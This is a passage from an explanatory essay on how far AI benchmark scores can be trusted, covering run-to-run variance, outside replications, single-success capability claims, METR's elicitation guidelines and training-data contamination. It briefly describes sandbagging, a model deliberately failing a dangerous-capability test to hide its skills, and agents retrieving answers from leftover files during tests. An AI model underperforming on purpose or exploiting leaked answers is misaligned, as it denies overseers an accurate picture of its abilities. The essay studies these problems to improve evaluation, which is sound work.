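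For each LiveMCPBench task, a model first lists the key points that a good attempt should cover, then grades the attempt against that list. It writes a new list on every run, so the same work could pass under one list and fail under a stricter one. The agent also started afresh each time, and Vaghasiya and colleagues could not tell how much of the spread in results came from each source. Separating the two would require grading a fixed set of transcripts many times.

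The standard deviation between runs, 5.4 points, is a little suspicious. If the 95 verdicts in a run are independent and the average pass rate is 69.4%, it should be no more than √(0.694 × 0.306/95), or 4.7 points. It would reach 4.7 only if every task were equally likely to pass. Tasks normally differ, which lowers the standard deviation. DeepSWE-preview's, for example, was 1.5 points when the corresponding maximum was 2.1. With only 23 runs, 5.4 could exceed 4.7 by chance. But something may also have affected many tasks in the same run, such as a fault in an online service the agent used. In that case the usual error bars, which assume independent results, would be too narrow.

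Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, used AI judges to detect changes in how willing models were to seek resources or comply with harmful requests. Most of the random variation came from the models rather than the judges, so extra questions improved precision more than a better judge would have. Kaplan also ran a "null test", which compares two samples from an unchanged model to check that the measured difference is close to zero. The same check would suit capability evaluations. A company that claims a three-point improvement could first show how often its evaluation produces a three-point difference between two runs of the same model.

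Neither repeated runs nor a null test will expose a mistake that the grader makes every time, because it affects all the scores equally.

### The same questions in other hands

Epoch AI has compared developers' published scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, with the scores it obtained itself. It chose one model from each of eight developers and found no statistically significant difference for any model. The last column below shows the smallest difference that would have been significant for each model.

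| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Difference | Needed for significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 points | 4.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 6.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 5.5 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 5.1 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 5.3 |
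| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 5.3 |

Epoch concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. Its test could have caught a developer that had added ten points to its score, but it had little chance of catching one that had added only two or three. An exaggeration had to be about six to nine points, depending on the model, for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

The eight differences are more informative together than individually, but Mistral's isn't comparable to the others. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch used one from a third party that the company had endorsed. Of the seven scores that developers reported themselves, six were higher than Epoch's, and the average difference was 1.1 points.

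Whether 1.1 points could be chance depends on the standard error. Epoch's standard errors of two to three points give a standard error of about 1.0 for the average of seven differences, which would make the result unremarkable, but they appear to be too large for this comparison. Epoch calculates them by Miller's method, which includes the error from the choice of questions. The developers used the same questions, so an unusually easy set would have raised both scores. The remaining error comes from variation between runs. Epoch normally runs GPQA Diamond 16 times per model, enough to reduce its own share of that variation to less than one point.

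The spread of the differences suggests a smaller error. Their standard deviation is only 1.0 point, so the standard error of their average is about 0.4, and a 95% interval for the average runs from 0.2 to 2.1 points. On this reading, the developers' scores really were slightly higher than Epoch's. But seven models are a small sample, and the result doesn't show that anyone exaggerated. The developers may have known better settings for their own models, or some feature of Epoch's setup may have lowered every model's score by a point. An average exaggeration of five points or more is very hard to reconcile with these numbers.

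Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch's average over 16 runs was 55%, with a standard error of 3 points. Epoch attributed the 10-point gap to different settings but couldn't identify which ones, because developers often don't publish their prompts and temperatures.

An outside team can accidentally change a score in many ways. Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on one of OpenAI's open models and got averages between 74% and 80% on GPQA Diamond, which is within the range of chance for 198 questions. Agents' scores depend much more on the setup. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness shifted scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The company that hosts the model can also affect the score, since some hosts cut answers short or return errors. When Epoch tested Google's Gemini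 3 Pro on FrontierMath, ten of the 290 problems still failed for technical reasons after at least ten retries. Epoch marked them wrong, which could have lowered the score by up to 3.4 points.

OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks because of infrastructure problems. Each model's score on the full benchmark could vary by up to 4.6 percentage points, depending on how it would have done on the other 23 tasks.

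### The two scores of o3

A replication can end up testing something different from the original evaluation, as a disagreement over FrontierMath shows. When OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, it said that o3 could solve more than 25% of the problems, far more than any earlier model. Gülen (2025) reports that Epoch tested o3 after its release the following April and got about 10%. The two test sets had 180 and 290 problems, so the 15-point gap is about four standard errors, and luck is a very poor explanation for it.

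Epoch had not taken part in OpenAI's tests. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI's score may have differed from Epoch's because OpenAI used a more powerful harness, let the model compute for longer, or used an earlier set of 180 problems rather than Epoch's later set of 290. OpenAI's chief research officer had said that the high score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings". The announcement gave two scores. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, noted that one was 10% or less and the other 25% or more, and that Epoch didn't know what the higher one meant.

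The model had changed too. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed the released o3 was a different model from the one previewed in December and had less computing power for each answer. On ARC Prize's benchmark of visual puzzles, the preview had scored 76% at its lower computing setting, while the released model scored 53% at its medium setting. Some of that drop may have another cause, because OpenAI had trained the preview on part of the puzzle collection.

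So Epoch's 10% was a fair measurement of the product customers could use. Readers should not have expected 25% from the released model, but Epoch's result doesn't show that OpenAI's 25% was false. Epoch also had ties to OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems and had access to their solutions, except those to a planned set of 50. An independent team that checks how a developer ran a test may still be unable to rule out that the developer had seen the answers.

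### New questions of the same kind

Fresh questions can test whether the original questions suited the system unusually well, which neither repeated runs nor an outside team can do. The new score will differ from the original even if nothing is wrong. If DeepSWE-preview attempted the same 500 tasks twice, the two scores should be within 4.2 points of each other 95% of the time. If the second run used 500 new tasks of equal difficulty, that range would widen to 5.9 points. A five-point drop on new tasks is therefore weak evidence that the first score was inflated.

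The new questions also need to be independent of one another. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage is likely to get several questions wrong. Miller calculated that allowing for this tripled the standard error of an Anthropic model's score on DROP. The test therefore measured that model's general ability about as precisely as 1,000 unrelated questions would have. Adding more questions about the same passages would have helped very little. Software benchmarks can have the same weakness when many of their tasks come from one project.

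Equal difficulty is the hardest condition to meet. People writing a new test can follow the old instructions exactly and still produce harder questions, which lowers every system's score. But the systems may still rank in the same order. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), has studied why they have driven progress in AI despite their faults. One reason is that rankings can change less than scores. In *ImageNot* (2024), Olawale Salaudeen and Hardt built a collection of images as large as ImageNet, the benchmark behind the deep-learning boom of the 2010s, but very different in content. When they retrained well-known image-recognition systems on it, the systems finished in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy, by contrast, often falls sharply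 after even small changes to a dataset.

FrontierMath later provided a partial parallel among language models. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version after finding errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that it corrected 135 problems and removed 12. backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch's announcement, reports that scores rose while the rankings stayed broadly similar. The old errors had evidently lowered most models' scores to a similar degree. But most of the problems were the same as before, so this was a much weaker test than a new set would have been.

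There is reason to expect the rankings of language models to be less stable than those of the systems in *ImageNot*. Salaudeen and Hardt trained every system on the same images, so none had more training relevant to the test than the others. Developers of language models choose their own training data, and a model trained heavily on questions like those in a benchmark may drop in rank when the questions change. Systems with nearly equal scores can also swap ranks by chance.

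A stable ranking helps a customer choose between two agents. It is less useful to the company that has one reproduced paper and has claimed that its agent can do the work, because the best agent in a ranking may still fail to reproduce most papers. To support that claim, the company needs a success rate measured on papers it did not choose for their suitability.

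## When one pass proves a capability

Some claims about an AI system don't need a success rate. A company that wants to know whether a model could break into its network learns most of what it needs the first time the model gets in. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) write in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that when a system completes a task, this "conclusively establishes" that it has the capability. They treat the result as a lower bound on what the system can do.

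This is an existence argument. The system did the task, so it can do the task. The argument's advantage is that unreported failures don't refute it. If the company with the research agent made ten attempts and reported only the pass, the agent's success rate might be very low, but the agent did reproduce the paper.

The argument is only as good as the statement that the system did it, which combines five claims:

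1. The success was real. The agent's code reproduces the paper's results, and the judge didn't accept a convincing failure.
2. The agent used permitted means, so it didn't copy the original authors' code.
3. The agent did the work itself, without a person supplying the difficult part.
4. The success wasn't luck.
5. The task represents the ability that the company claims.

If one of these is false, the pass usually proves a different ability. An agent that found the paper's code online has shown it can find and run code. If an engineer fixed the central bug, the engineer and the agent can do the task together. An agent that fooled its judge can produce work that looks right to that judge. In each case, it would be a mistake to keep the original description of the ability.

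Checking that a success was real can take as much work as grading a PaperBench attempt. To tell whether the agent used only permitted means, a reviewer has to know what it could see during the test and in training, and often only the developer knows that.

Barnett and Thiergart are cautious about inferring an ability from performance on a task. If a system answers 60% of the questions in a cybersecurity test, they would expect a similar score on other questions from the same set, but real attacks don't come from that set. A model may also do much better outside the test than in it, because real settings allow approaches that the evaluators never tested. One success therefore proves only that this system could do this task under these conditions, and any broader claim is a prediction.

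### The darts player who hits the bull's-eye

Luck can also undermine the existence argument, even when the test has no faults. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) recounts an example that the philosopher Anthony Kenny gave in 1975. A hopeless darts player hits the bull's-eye once in a lifetime and can't do it again. Kenny concluded that doing something doesn't imply having the ability to do it, contrary to what the existence argument assumes.

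Yet it sounds odd to tell someone that she wasn't able to do what she has just done. *Abilities and Success* explains why both reactions are tempting. Before a surfer takes a wave, "I can surf that wave" means that success is within her control, which a fluke wouldn't show. After she has surfed it, it seems to follow that she was able to.

The encyclopedia credits the philosopher Alfred Mele with a distinction that can explain both reactions. Anyone who rolls a six with a fair die had the *simple* ability to roll one. An *intentional* ability also requires some control over the result, and control may come in degrees. Kenny's darts player had the simple ability to hit the bull's-eye but not the intentional one. Likewise, one true success proves that an AI system has the simple ability but does not show how much control it had, which a customer who plans to use the system again needs to know.

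One way to measure control is to count successes. The philosopher Romy Jaster holds that a person has an ability if she succeeds in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which she intends to. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives*, count a language model as capable of solving a problem if its success rate is at least one in eight. They use a threshold to exclude lucky guesses. They treat a problem as beyond the model if the success rate is below about 2.3%, the upper limit that the rule of three gives after 128 attempts with no successes.

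The 2.3% cut-off can be misleading for long tasks because the chances of success at each step multiply, as in Epoch's ten-step example. In a five-step example from the same paper as the cut-off, a model that gets each step right 30% of the time completes the task in only 0.24% of attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 70%, the model completes the task 17% of the time and passes the one-in-eight threshold. Wang and colleagues call this a new capability, but one could reasonably call it an old capability that became more reliable, since the model could already do every step.

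### What it means for a model to try

Counting successes also leaves out why they happened. Philosophers have often explained ability by saying that a person can do something if she would do it if she tried. The encyclopedia describes a well-known difficulty with this: a good golfer can try an easy putt and miss, though she presumably had the ability to make it. A definition of ability for AI models has to allow for such failures and explain what trying means for something that may have no intentions.

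Philosophers of AI have adapted the conditional to deal with both problems. They define a model as having a capability if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at the task. The conditions include the prompt, the tools and the sampling settings. "Directed at the task" means that this explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than the alternatives do. It doesn't imply that the model has a mind.

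Evaluators can test such an explanation by changing the input and checking that the output changes only when the correct answer does. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, it should answer 58 when the 23 becomes a 24, and it should still answer 57 when the question spells out "plus". If the prompt had told the model to reply 57 to everything, it would get the original question right but would also answer 57 to 24 + 34.

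The company could do something similar with its research agent. The agent's results should change if the company alters the data behind the paper's experiments, but not if it only renames the files. An agent that was repeating the published figures from memory would still report them after the data changed.

By this standard, one pass on one question can't prove a capability, because it can't show reliability. Applying the definition also requires difficult judgements. For some tasks, almost any change to the input matters, and nobody knows exactly how much rewording stops a model from relying on memorised text. Two explanations can also predict the same behaviour in every test evaluators try. Still, the definition handles lucky successes better than a simple threshold does.

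### Guesses, cheap attempts and hints

Suppose a model answers a four-option multiple-choice question correctly by picking at random. It had the simple ability to do so, just like the person who rolled a six. It also passes the one-in-eight threshold, since random guesses are right one time in four. Wang and colleagues used their threshold for algebra problems without answer options, where guessing rarely works, but on a multiple-choice test it would count guessing as a capability. The conditional definition works better here because changing the order of the options doesn't change which one is correct, but can easily change which one the guesser picks.

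A single pass can rule out guessing if a system without the ability would almost never pass. A system that guesses at random has a 25% chance of getting one four-option question right and about a one-in-a-million chance of getting ten in a row. Its chance of producing a working program of several thousand lines is close enough to zero to ignore.

Succeeding rarely is different from guessing, and dismissing rare successes as luck can be dangerous. In *When Success Rates Mislead*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, recommends also reporting the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If a cyberattack works once in a hundred attempts and each attempt costs $1, a success costs $100 on average, which many attackers could afford.

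Irregular reports that a leading model solved a challenge based on misused cryptography in 1.7% of attempts, at $3.81 per attempt or $224 per success. In a longer challenge, which required moving through a network and exploiting a publicly known flaw, the model succeeded in 4.16% of attempts, at $40.18 per attempt or $965 per success. Irregular argues that evaluators should treat a challenge as practically solved when success costs this little. Under Wang and colleagues' definition, the cryptography challenge would be beyond the model's abilities, because 1.7% is below their 2.3% cut-off.

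An attacker can need to budget more than the average cost of a success. With a 1% success rate, there is a 37% chance that a hundred attempts will all fail, and it takes 299 attempts to have a 95% chance of at least one success. At $1 per attempt, the average cost is $100, but an attacker who wants that 95% chance needs about $300. The estimate of the average is very uncertain when it comes from only a few successes. One success in a hundred attempts is consistent with an average cost from about $18 to almost $4,000.

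Irregular's measure assumes that the attacker can keep trying. If a failed attempt alerts the defenders or closes off the route, the chance of success in the first few attempts matters more than the cost. A model with a 1% success rate could therefore be very useful to a criminal who attacks thousands of small businesses, but of little use to a spy with a single target.

Human hints make it unclear whether the system did the work. Restarting a crashed program contributes almost nothing to a proof or a cyberattack, but suggesting the central idea may contribute most of it. The clearest test is to rerun the system without the hint. If that is too expensive, evaluators can give the same hint to a weaker model. If the weaker model also succeeds, the hint probably removed most of the difficulty.

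Hints can be hard for outsiders to detect. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that rumours of their method had reached OpenAI before its researchers sent the single prompt that led to the solution. If that prompt passed on part of the method, the result would show that the model could complete a proof from a suggested approach, which is less impressive than finding the approach. The source of the idea would not affect whether the proof was valid.

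### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. It is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

The mathematician Michael Rubinstein checked the proof the next day. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) explains that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written checker also found no errors. Rubinstein published his scripts so that anyone could repeat the checks. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) notes that the proof could be wrong only if several checking programs all had unnoticed bugs.

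Someone also had to confirm that the code proved the right statement. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes how the Lean community used two independent tools to match the theorem to the version of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

These checks establish that the theorem is true, so Claude doesn't need to prove it again. The proof would be just as valid if Claude had only a one-in-ten-thousand chance of finding it. The checks also show the success was real, and guessing can't explain millions of lines of correct argument.

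The proof shows that Claude and an expert mathematician could reach this result together. It doesn't show how much of the work Claude did, or whether Claude could have succeeded alone or with someone who knew less about the subject. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026) reports that Alpöge's expertise played a major role in repeated attempts to get closer to the result, although he says that Claude left him behind near the end. Quanta contrasts his approach with the one behind 377 results that OpenAI released in October, almost all of which came from a simple prompt.

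It is also unclear how often Claude could repeat such work. Asking it to prove the Riemann hypothesis again would be a poor test because the proof is now public and a later model may have seen it. Evaluators would have to use other open problems and record every problem attempted, along with the computing power and human guidance each one received. OpenAI's 377 results are better evidence that a model can repeatedly find new mathematics with little help, but calculating a success rate would require knowing how many problems OpenAI tried.

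The proof gives even less information about abilities outside mathematics. Williams suggests that the kind of intelligence it required may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. In that case, a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

### Why a failure proves less than a success

Three months earlier, Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that the attempt had instead produced a new result on a related question, about how many zeros of a particular function must obey the hypothesis. According to Scientific American, Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work and had 60 other copies of itself vet its approaches. The mathematician James Maynard saw "no pathway" from these approaches to the hypothesis itself. He may well have been right, but the failure of those approaches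 didn't show what Claude could do with different ideas or more expert guidance. The later success also doesn't prove that the August version of Claude could have found the proof, since Alpöge may have used a newer one.

If a model has a capability whenever it succeeds reliably under *some* conditions, evaluators can prove the capability by finding one such set of conditions. To rule it out, they would have to show that the model fails with every possible prompt, harness and set of tools, and they can try only a few. Barnett and Thiergart therefore argue that evaluations can't establish upper bounds on what a system can do.

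The main example is OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. In CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting security flaws, it exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of programming error. Project Naptime later gave the same model a new harness, and it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% with several attempts. Repeating the original test in the old harness would never have revealed this ability.

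The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between general and specific abilities, which helps explain such cases. A trained tennis player who is miles from a court, without a racquet, still has the general ability to serve, but she lacks the specific ability because she is in no position to serve now. Likewise, a model may be able to write and debug software but fail a test because its harness gives it no way to run code. A filter that blocks every dangerous answer would take away the product's ability to give one, but the underlying model would still have that ability. The distinction matters if someone could steal the model and run it without the filter.

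A system might also fail deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Barnett and Thiergart describe a model that recognises a test for dangerous hacking skills and performs badly to hide them. Training it on examples of good performance might bring out the hidden ability, but only if people can provide the examples, which they couldn't do for a type of attack that no human has discovered.

They distinguish this danger from misuse by people. Evaluators judging the risk of misuse need to find only the abilities that an attacker could bring out, but a system pursuing its own aims might use abilities that no human had found. Their conclusion that a failure is not strong evidence of inability is right for a single failure or a half-hearted test. But if skilled people have tried for months to bring out an ability and still failed, the system is less likely to have it. Irregular therefore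 asks evaluators to report how much they spent on an unsolved task, including the cost of human help. Failure after $10,000 of computing is much stronger evidence of inability than failure after $2.

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do on their own, published guidelines in 2024 for deciding when a failure should count. Evaluators first improve the agent on a set of practice tasks, then measure it on separate test tasks. They should give the model at least basic training in following instructions and using tools, and run it in the best harness available. METR then divides the remaining failures into three types.

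| Type of failure | Example | What evaluators should do |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious: easy to fix and unrelated to the underlying ability | A bug cuts off the instructions, or the model refuses on ethical grounds | Fix the problem and rerun the task, correct it and continue, or count the attempt as a success |
| Real: no obvious fix | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea | Make a serious effort to fix it on the practice tasks, then count any failures that remain in the test |
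| Trade-off: a fix for one task may cause problems on others | The agent checks its work so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Fix it during the test, or fix it on the practice tasks and count any failures that remain |

Counting a refusal as a success is meant to estimate what the model could do if someone removed the refusals. The resulting score can credit the model with work it never did, which is a sensible precaution in a safety test but would be misleading in a claim about how well a product works.

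METR also recommends checking the evaluators' work. An outside reviewer can read the transcripts to confirm that every failed attempt is explained and correctly categorized. The evaluators should test their procedure on a model whose abilities they already know. They can also test it on a "password-locked" model, which shows a certain ability only when the prompt contains a password. If the procedure misses that ability, it could miss others too.

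At the end, the evaluators should declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, another team would then test that declaration by trying to find one. When METR published the guidelines, it had not yet run a full evaluation this way and described its recommendations as informed guesses. The declaration is also limited by what the evaluators know. Before Project Naptime, a team testing GPT-4 Turbo could honestly have said that it knew of no easy way to raise the 5% score to 71%.

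## Contamination and what it does to a score

Contamination usually makes a system look stronger than it is, while a poor harness can make it look weaker. If the company's agent reproduced the paper's original code from memory, it might well fail on another paper whose code was not in its model's training data.

In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) argue that reading relevant material before a test counts as contamination only when it lets a system reach its score without the ability that the developer claims. A model that has read which gene causes a rare disease can fairly use that fact on a test of medical knowledge. But if the test is supposed to show that the model can work out the gene from raw evidence, the same reading is contamination because the model can recall the answer instead.

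### How answers reach a system

The simplest form of contamination is a copy of the test in the training data. This can happen because many benchmarks are public and developers collect training text from the web. Developers can search that text for long runs of words that also appear in the test and delete the matches. Outsiders usually can't check for copies, because most developers keep their training data secret.

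A search for matching words misses translated or reworded questions. Angulo and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which training on reworded test questions raised a model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to GPT-4's level on the test. They group reworded questions with exact copies because keeping the test private would have prevented both leaks.

Keeping test questions private doesn't prevent contamination when the material behind them is already public. Each task in SWE-bench Verified comes from a bug that programmers had reported and fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. A model can learn the fix from the project itself without encountering the benchmark. AI developers have good reasons to train on that code, so they are unlikely to remove it all from their training data.

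An agent can also find the answer during the test by searching the web or files left on the machine, as Claude did with the version history of earlier attempts. This can happen even if the benchmark appeared after the model's training ended, and the same model may find the answers in one run but not in another. Angulo and colleagues conclude that a benchmark's makers can't certify a score as free of this kind of leak; only whoever ran the test can.

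### Tuning a model to a benchmark

A developer can raise a score without using any of the test questions, for example by training the model on thousands of similar exercises or on the grader's expected answer format. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, call this "benchmaxxing" and use "benchleaking" for when the test examples themselves enter the training data. Like practice on past exam papers, benchmaxxing can teach a real skill, but often a narrower one than the score suggests.

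Changing a benchmark's tasks slightly can reveal contamination. MaxxBench alters the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from the coding benchmark DeepSWE (not the agent DeepSWE-preview). When Qin and colleagues ran two models on both versions, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. One would expect such drops from models tuned to the original tasks, but the altered tasks may also be harder.

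Kimi K3.1 Pro also showed signs of a leak. Terminal-Bench 4.0 grades agents with hidden tests, and an AI judge found that the model stated a rule that appeared only in those tests on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the older Kimi K3. When Qin and colleagues asked the models to list their instructions, the counts were 34 of 66 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 6 of 66 for Kimi K3. One task asked for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale and gave no vocal ranges, yet Kimi K3.1 Pro listed all four ranges that the hidden test checked. Vocal ranges are fairly standard, so the model could have guessed them. The difference between the two models is harder to explain by guessing, although a more knowledgeable model might guess better.

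### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers screen 1,699 tasks from an earlier benchmark and keep 500. By early 2026 the best score was rising slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) examined whether the remaining failures were caused by the models' limitations or by flaws in the benchmark.

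OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for a perfect programmer.

In 49 of the 82, the tests required a particular way of writing the fix. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description left out. For example, a task from the mathematics library SymPy described one bug, but its tests covered three. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

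The 59.4% applies to tasks that were hard for o3, not to the whole benchmark. If no honest solver could pass any of the 82 tasks, which are 16.4% of the 500, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the record. The true ceiling could be higher, because some of the 82 were very difficult but not impossible, or lower, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, which added 6.2 percentage points to its score. The tests for one of these tasks, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1. Tests that reject solutions written from the description alone can therefore favour a model that has memorised the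 original fix.

OpenAI looked for leaks more widely by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had the task description, the original fix and the tests, and could try different approaches over 15 turns. An AI judge rated how much new information each response revealed. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer to the model, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

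All three models reproduced details of some tasks. GPT-5.2 gave the exact code change for a Django login bug after seeing a fragment of the description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the changed file word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identification number, reproduced the corrected pattern for checking usernames and the line numbers of the change.

OpenAI concluded that all the models had trained on at least some of the problems and solutions, and stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. It also found evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had trained on. But it did not publish the share of tasks that had leaked, so nobody can use the audit to calculate how much of the 80.9% came from memory.

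### Training on the test on purpose

Researchers can measure the effect of a leak directly by training one model with the test questions and another without them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, separately training three versions of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters.

| Training examples | Average over six benchmarks | Minerva Math |
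|---|---|---|
| 15,000 clean examples | 42.5% | 34.0% |
| 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of all six benchmarks | 53.3% | 44.5% |
| 1.2 million clean examples | 61.2% | 37.5% |

Adding fewer than 4,000 contaminated examples improved scores more than half as much as adding 1.2 million clean ones. Scores rose on five of the six benchmarks and stayed the same on the other. The contaminated model still failed nearly half the questions it had trained on, so a mediocre score doesn't show that a model hasn't seen the test.

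Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters from scratch, with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH benchmark's 5,000 test problems in the training data. With up to 10 copies, scores stayed near those of models trained without the test problems. At about 100 copies, scores jumped to the maximum.

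A single copy lowered the models' loss, though the effect did not show in their scores. Loss is lower when a model assigns higher probability to the reference solutions. The team fitted curves to the results to estimate the lowest loss that models of any size could reach by training on the clean data. Almost every model trained on at least one copy was already below that limit. The estimate depends on extending the curves far beyond the models in the experiment.

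The high scores came from memorised text. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, even the most contaminated models they tested this way scored essentially zero. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1, which makes a model's output more random, roughly halved the scores of models with little contamination but cut those of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. Scores fell most on problems with long solutions, because one wrong word could stop the model from reproducing the rest of the memorised text.

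These numbers don't carry over directly to large models. One hundred copies of MATH made up about 2% of the largest model's training data. A developer would need about 145,000 copies to reach the same share of a 10-trillion-token training set. Model size also matters, because larger models in the experiment gained more from the same number of copies, though they lost that advantage sooner with further training on fresh text. The experiment therefore doesn't show that ten copies are safe for a large model.

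The small models also had almost no mathematical ability, so they could score only from memory. A large model can combine a partly memorized solution with real skill. That may be why the 13-billion-parameter model gained so much from reworded questions, while what the small models had memorized didn't help once the wording changed. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment couldn't show how memory and reasoning would interact in larger models. More generally, a leak's effect depends on how often the test appeared in the model's training data, what the model was trained on afterwards and how evaluators run it.

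### Marking every leaked answer wrong

In November 2026, Qin and colleagues proposed correcting contaminated scores with an "Anti-Hack" score, which counts every leaked question as wrong but keeps it in the total. They tested four base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants.

To find leaked test questions, researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models went on to write out other questions from the same test. A question counted as leaked only if the model wrote its full text, any answer options and the reference answer. After one question from OpenBookQA, a test of basic science, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base produced 15 more, and 14 of them matched the test completely. On the programming test HumanEval, it reproduced the misspelling "examble".

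ERNIE's average across 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved it from first place to last. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base lost 5.0 points, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base 1.5 and Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base 1.3. Part of each loss is spurious. WinoGrande, one of the 20, consists of paired sentences that differ by a single word, so a model given one can often produce the other without having trained on it. Qin and colleagues say that these matches are not evidence of a leak, but their score still counts them as wrong. They account for about a third of DeepSeek's and Hy3's losses.

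A larger problem is that a model may be able to solve a question it has seen. Readers can use the published percentages to work out how ERNIE did on the leaked questions and on the rest.

| Benchmark | Share leaked | Original score | Anti-Hack score | Correct among leaked questions | Correct among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96% | 100% | 4% | 100% | 100% (6 questions) |
| OpenBookQA | 85% | 99% | 14% | 99% | 97% (73) |
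| GSM8K | 80% | 91% | 17% | 92% | about 86% (about 260) |
| GPQA-Main | 35% | 59% | 33% | 76% | 50% (293) |

On GPQA-Main, a set of difficult science questions, ERNIE did much better on the leaked questions than on the others. If the leaked questions were no easier, and the others had not leaked, its score without the leak would have been about 50%, close to the other three models' scores of 48% to 51%. The leak would then have added about 9 points, but the Anti-Hack score deducts 26. Under the same assumptions, the leak would have added about 5 points on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, where the Anti-Hack score deducts 74.

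The Anti-Hack score is therefore a reasonable measure of how much of a result rests on questions with no detected leak, but a poor estimate of what the model would have scored without the leak. It can also still include leaked questions, because a model may have learned questions that it didn't write out.

### Exposure without reliance

Evaluators can better tell whether a system relied on a leak by removing the leak and running the question again. Anthropic did this with BrowseComp, a test in which agents search the web for hard-to-find facts. Because the test requires web access, evaluators have to block pages that give away the benchmark's answers instead of disconnecting the web.

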